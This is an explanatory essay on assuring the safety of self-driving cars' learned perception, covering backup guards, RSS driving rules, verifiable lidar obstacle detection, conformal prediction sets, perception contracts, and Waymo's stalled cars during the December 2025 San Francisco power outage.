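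Unnecessary braking is another problem. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 240 kilometres a day and its guard braked needlessly once per 1,000 kilometres, the fleet would make more than 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops a day. The main system could avoid some of these by choosing manoeuvres that do not trigger the guard, but it would then drive less well than it otherwise could.

A guard with learned perception could detect hazards earlier and respond more gently, but engineers could not assure it. Jha and colleagues argue that if conventional software could model the street well enough to check the car's whole plan, the main system could use that software too. They add that if the guard needs its own neural networks, those networks will probably receive less development and testing than the main ones. They therefore endorse simple guards for last-second braking and for checking that the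 car is inside its operational design domain, but not as the main source of assurance.

### Eight ways to combine guards and learning

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. In the table, an action guard is a conventional program that checks planned actions against a world model built by learned perception. A backup guard has its own sensing, uses no learning, and is fully assured by conventional methods.

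| Design | Learned perception | Action guard | Backup guard | Is the whole system assured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system | None | None | No |
| 2 | One system | None | One | Yes |
| 3 | One system | Uses the main world model | None | No |
| 4 | One system | Uses the main world model | One | Yes |
| 5 | Two different systems, each with its own world model | Uses the second world model | None | No |
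| 6 | Two different systems that build one world model | Uses the joint world model | None | Weakly |
| 7 | Two different systems that build one world model | Uses the joint world model | One | Yes |
| 8 | Two different systems that build one world model | Uses the joint world model | Several, each for narrow conditions | Yes |

Only the designs with a backup guard get a plain yes. An action guard may be free of faults and still approve a fatal manoeuvre, because it checks the plan against a world model that may lack a pedestrian. A second perception system doesn't solve this if nothing compares the two world models. Merging both systems' results into one model helps somewhat, since each may supply what the other missed. (Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to merge them by predicting sensor readings.)

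A yes in the table means only that engineers could assure the system. Passengers might still not tolerate it, because with a backup guard alone, every dangerous mistake by the networks leads to emergency braking. The other layers are meant to make emergency braking rare.

Nuclear power stations guard their operational control system with two further systems. The operational system runs the plant efficiently. If conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back within a safe range while the plant keeps running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is worth having even without the same level of assurance, because it can avoid shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

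Suppose a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A backup guard would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. A safety layer between the two could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes as a precaution. With invented numbers, if the main system makes a dangerous mistake once per 1,000 hours and the safety layer handles 99% of them, the backup guard has to act on such mistakes only once per 100,000 hours.

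The most elaborate design gives each backup guard its own micro-ODD, a narrow set of operating conditions. In traffic, a forward radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could reduce speed instead of braking hard. A separate detector would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard, and it too would need assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the conditions may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for distinguishing a highway from a traffic jam, but less so for recognising a construction zone.

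### Rules that are only as good as the world model

The best-known action guard is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns principles of careful driving into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where its view is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

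The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a during the reaction time, then brakes only at the modest rate b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 43 metres. If the actual gap is smaller, the rear car must brake.

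Conventional software can check such rules easily, and researchers have proved theorems about them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide along the lane. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the larger promise of RSS as zero accidents if every car follows the rules.

These results assume that the reported positions and speeds of the cars are correct. If perception reports that the front car is moving at 20 metres per second when it is really moving at 15, the formula still gives 43 metres, although the safe gap is now 54. If perception misses a stopped truck, the car needs a gap of 68 metres but never applies the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same objection to RSS and similar proposals. They argue that a pedestrian missing from the main system's world model is also missing from the guard's.

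They suggest giving the safety layer its own perception, which would only need to detect objects and draw a generous box around each, without distinguishing bicycles from pedestrians. The simpler task might make this perception more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that this would be hard to prove. The safety layer's world model will also sometimes disagree with the main system's, which can cause false alarms.

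### Do two imperfect systems make a safe one?

Suppose the main system and its guard each fail once in 10,000 demands. As with the camera and the lidar earlier, both fail together only once in 100 million demands if their failures are independent, but far more often if even a few coincide:

joint failure rate = main system's failure rate × share of its failures that coincide with the guard's

The two systems are independent only if this share is no higher than the guard's overall failure rate, here one in 10,000. It is likely to be higher, because some situations are hard for any perception system. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, and each system fails in 10% of hard situations and never in easy ones. Each then fails once in 10,000 demands overall. Even if their failures within the hard situations are unrelated, both fail in 1% of those situations, or once in 100,000 demands, which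 is 1,000 times the rate independence would give.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged her several metres. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Two separate teams could easily have left out the same case.

Confirming by testing that the guard and the main system fail independently would take an enormous amount of data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 10,000 of the main system's failures coincides with a guard failure, developers would need to observe about 30,000 main-system failures and find that the guard worked every time. If the main system fails once per 10,000 demands, this takes 300 million demands. Testing the combined system directly for a failure rate of one in 100 million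 takes the same number, so arguing from independence saves no testing. Showing that less than 1% of the main system's failures coincide with a guard failure would take only 3 million demands.

Engineers can argue that a conventionally engineered guard probably contains no faults. A guard without faults works in hard situations as well as easy ones, so it doesn't matter whether the main system's failures are concentrated in the hard ones. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the guard contains a fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most the product of the two, or one in 10 million. But this requires a guard that can detect objects and is also simple enough to verify.

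### Detecting obstacles by geometry

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed an existing lidar program that has no neural network. They point out that a car needs to know only an obstacle's position to avoid it, not its class. Overestimating the distance to the obstacle is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit. An underestimate may make the car brake early but does not stop it from avoiding the obstacle.

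A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, which measure a column of points in each direction. Starting from the lowest point, the program calculates the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is near 0°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

The program is certain to detect an upright obstacle if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope rises from 0° on the flat road to 90° between those two points. It changes in two steps, first from the last road point to the obstacle and then up the obstacle's surface. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one must be 45° or more, which exceeds the 10° threshold. Beams spread out with distance, so a more distant obstacle must be taller for two beams to hit it. Bansal and colleagues also derived conditions for obstacles that only one beam hits, sloping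 surfaces, hills, measurement noise, and objects with a gap underneath, such as a car's rear end.

The guarantee has three conditions:

- The beams must return to the sensor. Fog, rain, dust and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. At 75 metres, the sensor they studied needs a width of about 17 centimetres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. A roof-mounted lidar therefore cannot cover the first few metres around the car, which needs additional sensors.

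They tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away to meet the third condition and also posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two boxes.

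Many of the 7,565 detections were repeated views of the same object. Even if all of them were independent, the test alone would show only that the program misses fewer than about one object in 2,500. The theorem justifies greater confidence if its conditions hold. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points into objects and remove false detections. An error in those steps could still delete a real obstacle.

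### A guard that brakes for what the network missed

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a guard around this program. It compares the obstacles it detects with the main system's list. If one is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping, the guard brakes. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and those moving away, up to a maximum speed:

safe speed = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

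Here a is the car's braking rate, L is the delay before braking, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a small margin. For the rear of a sedan and the lidar in their simulator, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. They had assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds but measured a worst case of about 48, which would lower the limit to 63 km/h.

The simulation covered 2,400 runs in which a car approached a vehicle in its lane, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the main system's list. At starting speeds below the limit, the guard did as well as the ideal, a car that braked from the first moment. At higher speeds it had more collisions than the ideal but still prevented some.

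The limit depends heavily on the sensor and the weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and that dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The table applies their formula to other conditions, with the same braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared.

| Sensor and conditions | Certain detection up to | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lidar with 32 lasers, clear air | 21 m | 64 km/h |
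| Same lidar, haze | 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Same lidar, dense fog | 1 m | No guarantee |
| Waymo's lidar with 64 lasers, clear air, obstacles at least half a metre high | 75 m | 120 km/h |

In dense fog, the beams from the roof would not reach the road, so the method stops working. Better hardware could extend the guarantee to freeway speeds in clear air. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the geometry to air taxis.

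### Reducing unnecessary stops

This guard has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard use lane positions from the main neural network. The guard then brakes for an obstacle the network missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

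Each design was tested ten times in a driving simulator with an obstacle hidden from the main system. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded car crashed every time, while both the old and the new guard always stopped it. With the obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed. The unguarded car finished the route in all ten runs, the car with the old guard in one, and the car with the new guard in seven. In a separate test, the guard passed the missing obstacle to the main planner, which could then steer around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

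Standards normally forbid a safety component from relying on information from learned models. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is an exception, because a car that detects lanes incorrectly is in danger whether or not its guard uses the lane positions. They proved that the guard keeps its original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output.

That condition concerns the flow of information and does not make failures statistically independent. In the experiment, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unusual street could corrupt both. When both are wrong, the new guard protects less well than the old one. Suppose wrong lanes cause a crash 30% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and wrong lanes mislead the guard 40% of the time. The chance of a crash when both outputs are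 wrong is then 65% without a guard, 30% with the old guard and 44% with the new one. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection comparatively mature, but Waymo's trouble with closed lanes suggests that the painted lanes are not always the ones a car should follow.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested a lidar guard on a physical rover in a corridor. The guard limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped it at close range. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, during which the rover could travel at most 30 centimetres. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many false stops. The researchers shrank those zones, reasoning that the neural network could not command more than 1 metre per second.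 The protection at the sides therefore relied partly on a property of the neural network, the component the guard was meant to protect against.

### Which accidents would this guard prevent?

A lidar guard is well suited to novel objects because it doesn't need to recognise them. If the main system misses a deer standing in the road, the guard brakes. But if the main system detects the deer and labels it a cyclist, the guard does nothing, even if the main system predicts the deer's path wrongly. Bansal and colleagues intend the guard not to intervene once the main system has detected an obstacle, because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic and the guard cannot compare those risks.

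They cite the Tempe crash as one reason for their design. But Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and failed to predict where she would go. A guard that only compared lists of obstacles might not have intervened. A stricter guard that braked for anything in the car's path would have been more likely to intervene, but it would also have made more unnecessary stops.

The guarantee also does not cover most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls. A gap between two cones contains no obstacle, and a car can illegally pass a school bus on an empty stretch of road. The Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer then hit a vehicle crossing its path, and the guarantee does not cover crossing traffic.

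The guard could still protect a worker standing in a closed lane if the neural network failed to detect him. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs about 52 metres to stop. The lidar in Waymo's recordings can guarantee detection at that distance in clear air, but not in haze.

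## Can mathematics guarantee safe action when perception may be wrong?

Bansal and colleagues could prove a theorem about their lidar program because they could define an obstacle by what a lidar measures, namely a sharp change in slope between neighbouring points. Nobody can define a pedestrian by what a camera measures. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would have to prove a statement of this form:

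for every image x in P, the network's answer is "pedestrian"

The proof can't start until somebody has defined P, the set of all images that show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that any grid of colour values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head doesn't solve the problem because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) objects, nobody can specify which pixel patterns are legs either. A definition of P that a computer could check would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the car could run it instead of the network.

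Researchers have tried several substitutes for P. The most common, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is a collection of small regions, one around each training image. A prover can try to show that the network's answer stays the same throughout each region. These regions are tiny compared with ordinary changes in a scene. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a pale wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by 150 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A region might allow a change of only eight steps, so the proof would not cover the same pedestrian a moment later.

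*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator to define pedestrians. Engineers would prove that a network avoids whatever the simulator draws when it is set to include a pedestrian. This would require a mathematical description of how the simulator draws, and the result would hold only for simulated pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to define stop signs. Engineers train it to recognise the signs, then try to prove that the driving network slows down whenever the second network detects one. If both networks miss the same sign, the car can drive through the junction without slowing down and still satisfy the proved property.

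Other methods leave P undefined. Engineers accept that perception will sometimes be wrong, put a bound on how often or by how much, and choose actions that are safe as long as the errors stay within that bound.

### Acting safely for every likely class

Salay and Czarnecki show how this could work for the person walking a bicycle, to whom the classifier gave 55% for cyclist, 40% for pedestrian and 5% for car. The classifier reports a credible set instead of its top answer. This is the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, here 95%. Cyclist, the most probable class, gives only 55%, and adding pedestrian brings the total to exactly 95%. The set is therefore {cyclist, pedestrian}, which includes the true class, pedestrian.

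The planner then looks for an action that is safe for both classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car can safely pass a cyclist at 40 km/h with 1.5 metres to spare, but must slow to 20 km/h and leave 2.5 metres for a pedestrian, who might step sideways. Passing at 20 km/h with a 2.5-metre gap is safe for both. The method comes from work in 2020 that extended RSS, Mobileye's driving rules. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives the general rule that an action must be safe for every precise world model consistent with the uncertain one.

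If the set contains the true class at least 95% of the time, the action is safe at least 95% of the time. This requires two conditions:

- The probabilities must be calibrated. If objects with these scores turned out to be cars 20% of the time, the set would contain the true class only 80% of the time.
- Some action must be safe for every class in the set. Suppose an object ahead is either a cardboard box or a crouching child, and a truck is following too closely. Driving on could kill a child, while braking hard for a box could cause a pointless rear-end collision.

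A level of 95% is also far too low for a car. If a car passes 1,000 objects an hour, up to 50 of the prediction sets could lack the true class. Developers can raise the level, but at 99% the set for the person with the bicycle already includes "car", so it contains every class the system can assign and gives the planner no information about the object. Clear cases would still produce small sets, so this loss of information would mainly affect unusual objects.

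A set of classes also helps only with objects that the system has detected. The 2021 review describes a related case study in which the researchers handled uncertainty about a road user's type but left uncertainty about its existence and motion for later.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal prediction builds similar sets without calibrated probabilities. It works with any classifier, even one with poor confidence scores, though a poor classifier produces large sets. For example, developers might want sets that contain the true class at least 90% of the time.

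1. They set aside labelled objects that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each object, they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If a pedestrian received 40% for pedestrian, the score is 0.60.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new object, the set includes every class whose score would be no higher than 0.65, which means every class with a probability of at least 35%.

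For the person with the bicycle, this again gives {cyclist, pedestrian}. The general guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the true class ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developers will tolerate, 10% in the example. The formula works because the new object's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, if the object comes from the same source as the other 99. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true class.

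The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. Objects recorded in summer and objects met in a snowstorm are not exchangeable. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add that the guarantee is an average over all objects. Nobody can guarantee the same coverage for each possible input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data. If one object in 100 is a person on a recumbent cycle, the guarantee of 90% overall coverage can still hold even when the set leaves out "cyclist" every time.

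Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to achieve very low error rates. With n labelled cases, the lowest error rate for which it gives a useful threshold is 1 / (n + 1). For an error rate of one in a million, developers need 999,999 labelled cases, and with fewer, the prediction set has to include every class. Failure-free testing needs even more, about three million cases, to show the same rate.

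### A deer is never in the set

All these sets can contain only classes from the classifier's own list. If the list is cyclist, pedestrian and car, no set can contain "deer", so coverage for deer is zero. Raising the confidence level does not help, because even a set with all three classes leaves out deer.

The overall figure hardly reveals this. Xie and colleagues proved that if p is the probability that the next object belongs to a class absent from the labelled data, then:

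1 − α − p ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − p

If half of all new objects belonged to new classes, coverage could not exceed 50%, whatever the target. But if only one object in 10,000 belonged to a new class, a 90% target would still guarantee at least 89.99% coverage, and developers who checked only the average would see almost no problem.

Xie and colleagues propose adding a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for any class not yet seen. Their test for when to add it is related to a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating the chance that the next observation will be a new species. The estimate is the share of past observations whose species appeared only once. If 10,000 labelled road objects included five kinds seen exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a new kind would be about one in 2,000.

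With the joker, the sets reach their target coverage even when new classes keep appearing, but the guarantee is an average. If novel objects are much rarer than the error rate the developers tolerate, a system could leave out the joker every time and still meet its target. To give most deer a joker, the system must detect that they are novel, and Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this in every situation. The labelled data must also record rare kinds separately instead of putting them under "other".

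### Robots that plan with prediction sets

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal sets on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had to cross a 70-metre-long area while keeping 4 metres from people, 2 metres from trucks, 1 metre from cars and half a metre from trees. Its software divided the area into cells and estimated the probability of each class in each cell.

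The researchers calibrated the system on 50 simulated areas whose contents they knew. For each area, they recorded the worst error in any cell, at any time, along ten routes. Because they used the worst error rather than the average, the guarantee covered a whole journey. During a test, the robot considered each cell's set of possible classes and assumed the one that required it to keep the greatest distance. If this left no route to the goal, the robot explored until some of the sets shrank.

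They compared this with one robot that built its sets from the raw probabilities and another that used only the most likely class. A map counted as correct only if every set on the journey contained the true class.

| Method | Target | Maps correct | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
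| Sets from raw probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely class | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Many of the failures of the two simpler methods involved a person partly hidden by trees. The most likely class for the cell was "tree", so the robot came too close. The conformal set for the same cell contained tree, person and free space, so the robot kept the distance required for a person. With conformal sets, the robot clearly completed more missions at the 90% target. At the 95% target the difference was about three missions out of 60, which could be due to chance.

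The researchers then changed the number and positions of the trees and moved the time from midday to dawn or dusk, without recalibrating. At the 90% target, the share of correct maps fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. The share of completed missions fell only from 96.7% to 93.4%, because a wrong set does harm only if it affects the route. The new arrangement of trees mattered more than the light. These changes are mild compared with what a car encounters in a year, and every object still belonged to a known class. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a robot that predicts how people around it will move. In unfamiliar scenes, coverage could temporarily fall below the 90% target.

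Developers can also apply conformal prediction to an obstacle's position instead of its class. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used a network that draws boxes around obstacles and measured how much they had to enlarge the boxes in each calibration room to cover every obstacle from every viewpoint. For a safety target of 85%, they had to extend the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side. An area remains blocked only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes from every viewpoint so far, so free space opens up within a few steps.

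A four-legged robot then crossed a real room in 30 arrangements of chairs and was safe in 90% of them. A version calibrated on the average viewpoint enlarged the boxes by only 2 centimetres and collided in half of its trials. Calibrating on the average failed because the robot's choice of path took it to viewpoints that were rare in the calibration data. A 90% result from 30 trials is consistent with a true safety rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%, and none of the obstacles moved. Still, a guarantee about boxes suits novel objects better than a guarantee about a set of classes, because a box can be correct even if the object inside it is unknown.

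### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how far perception may be wrong in each situation, and engineers then prove that the controller is safe within those limits. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M as a rule that assigns to each true state x a set of permitted reports, M(x). The state might consist of the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. The contract has to meet two conditions:

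- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the report that perception produces in state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the car is in a safe region R and the controller acts on any report in M(x), the car stays in R.

Engineers can verify correctness mathematically because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion, so they don't have to define what a vehicle looks like. All the uncertainty about the neural network is in the conformance condition, which researchers have so far checked against data rather than proved.

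Suppose the contract allows reported distances to be wrong by up to 10%, and both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. In the earlier example, the RSS formula gave a safe gap of 43 metres at this speed. A controller that brakes only when the reported gap falls below 43 metres fails the correctness condition, because the true gap could be only 39 metres when perception reports 43. Raising the braking threshold by 10%, to 47.3 metres, allows for this error and satisfies the condition.

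Researchers in the same field have used contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested a variant on a real quadcopter. Their controller received a set of possible positions learned from data and landed the quadcopter safely, while a controller without these sets failed.

### Correcting perception while the car drives

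A contract starts from the true state, but a moving car has only perception's report, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. Their program finds all the states that could have produced the report, picks the most dangerous one still in the safe region, and sends it to the controller in place of the report. Suppose perception reports a gap of 45 metres and may be off by 10% of the true gap. The true gap is then between 40.9 and 50 metres. If the safe region starts at 43 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 43.

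They proved that the corrected car stays in the safe region under these assumptions:

- The car starts in the safe region, and the controller would keep it there if perception were perfect.
- The program can rank states by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.
- The true state is always among those the program considers possible.
- The environment varies only in ways that experts have listed in advance, such as fog and rain.

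To find the possible states, the researchers trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, so repeated runs on the same report give a range of answers. The network learned from 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, recorded during three hours of simulated driving. The tests used the CARLA driving simulator, where a car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. One network detected the vehicle and another detected the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

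With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather and left its lane or crashed in the other 45. The researchers had searched for weather that would make perception fail, so this is not a normal failure rate. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 scenarios, or 73%, and these runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

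| Steering controller | Safe with perfect perception | Safe with the networks | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Stanley | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Simplified kinematic | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the range the program considered possible, which violated one of the theorem's assumptions. On test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, ten readings in a row would all satisfy the assumption about 40% of the time. The car did better than that suggests, presumably because many misses are small or harmless.

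The large differences between controllers are harder to explain, since all three used the same perception. The controllers may have steered the car into different states, some of which were rare in the training data. If so, this is the problem Dixit and colleagues avoided by calibrating on the worst viewpoint.

The results are encouraging for fog and rain, which experts can list in advance, but they provide no evidence about novel objects. The state in these experiments describes one lane and one vehicle ahead, so the program cannot represent a deer beside the road, and the proof does not cover a collision with one.

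### Guaranteed Safe AI and the open world

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to AI systems in general. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work among its priorities, citing Dalrymple and colleagues.

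One approach in the programme is to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. The Singapore document concedes that this won't work for everything. A physicist who discovered a way to steer rockets could typically write a program for it, but not for how they recognise their own mother. For a car, this makes planning and braking much better candidates for proof than perception.

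In 2024, *proveably safe self driving cars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that cars could be an early success for the programme. It proposed starting with a verified operating-system kernel and adding a verified guard that keeps the car within the RSS rules. In the safety argument, perception would be a component with a known failure rate, like brakes and engines.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected in a signed comment. He considered the approach sound for known hazards and thought engineers already know how to measure uncertainty about familiar inputs. But a car must also measure its uncertainty about things unlike anything in its training data. To do this, its network needs internal features that separate the unknown from the known, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it has them. Predicting movement poses the same problem, because toddlers, kangaroos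 and riders of newly invented vehicles all move differently. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because the proof would need a perfect measure of this uncertainty.

The essay's author agreed with that in general but said the essay made a narrower claim, about designing cars that do not cause accidents. Proving that a program has no exploitable bugs is similarly worthwhile, even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author adopted the phrase for the essay's title.

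Another commenter, Oliver, argued that the RSS proofs assume an extremely simplified world, and that the main difficulty is carrying them over to real roads. The essay had said that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After this exchange, the author changed "have" to "cause". A third commenter doubted that a guard could be provably safe and still let the car drive well. The author acknowledged that this was the hardest part but did not think it was unsolvable.

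Dietterich's conclusion seems right for proofs without assumptions, but his reason is slightly too strong. A guarantee about the accident rate needs only an upper limit on how often unknown things cause harm, not a perfect measure of uncertainty about each one. Developers could estimate that limit from past driving, much as Good and Turing's method estimates how often new species will turn up. But the estimate is valid only while future driving resembles past driving, and a newly popular kind of vehicle could make it wrong within months.

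The narrower claim that the car won't cause accidents has the same difficulty. It holds when a pedestrian jumps out too late for any driver to stop. But a car that hits a child in plain view because its network missed her has caused the accident, so the proof depends on the failure rate assigned to perception. Engineers can measure the failure rate of brakes by testing many copies under known conditions, but to measure it for perception they would need a representative sample of everything the car will ever meet.

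## What should a system do when it meets something it cannot identify?

No sample of road scenes covers everything a car will meet, so developers also have to decide what the car should do when its perception system produces no usable output. Detecting an unknown object prevents harm only if the car then responds safely. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
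|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow down | Somewhere a stationary car endangers nobody | The car blocks others or stops in the path of a danger |
| Ask a person | A working connection and a free, competent helper | The helper answers late or wrongly |
| Stay out of such situations | Advance warning of where and when they will arise | The hazard appears without the expected warning |
| Learn the new kind of object | Examples, correct labels and time | The danger comes before the lesson, or the update damages older knowledge |

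### When stopping is not safe

After a failure, a car should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means parking at the roadside. Bloomfield and Rushby give a halted train as an example of a safe failure. But a halted train is safe largely because signals keep other trains off its track, and a car that stops in a traffic lane has no such protection.

Slowing down is often the better first step. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 30 km/h. If it slows early, it can get closer to the object before it has to decide what to do, and its sensors collect more views of the object. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds. Slowing is less useful on a freeway, where faster traffic is coming up behind.

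The largest public test of stopping came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

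According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops.) More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo also points out that the total includes waits in ordinary congestion. But Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

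*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo car to make room for more fire engines, and a third car blocked a unit heading to a different fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets.

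The cars had recognised most of the dark signals but stopped because they weren't certain enough to go. Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars running the same software did it in the same part of the city. A safety analysis of each car separately would miss the combined effect.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition. He would arguably rate such a system lower on the industry's scale of automation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

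By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already written about 50 reports that year of interference by driverless cars, according to the City & County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

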